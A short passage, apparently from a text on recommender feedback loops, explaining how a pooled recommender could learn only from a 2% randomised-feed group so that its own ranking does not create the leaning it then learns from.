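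A pooled recommender has a remedy that a personalised one lacks. It could give 2% of readers a coin-flip feed and use only their clicks to decide what everyone else sees. The leading position would then have no influence on the clicks the recommender learns from, provided those readers don't pick up their opinions from the other 98%. With the running example's weights and an average prejudice of 0.30, the recommender would lose about five clicks per thousand headlines. The feed would still amplify the audience's own leaning, but it could no longer create a leaning that the recommender then learns from as if it were the audience's own.
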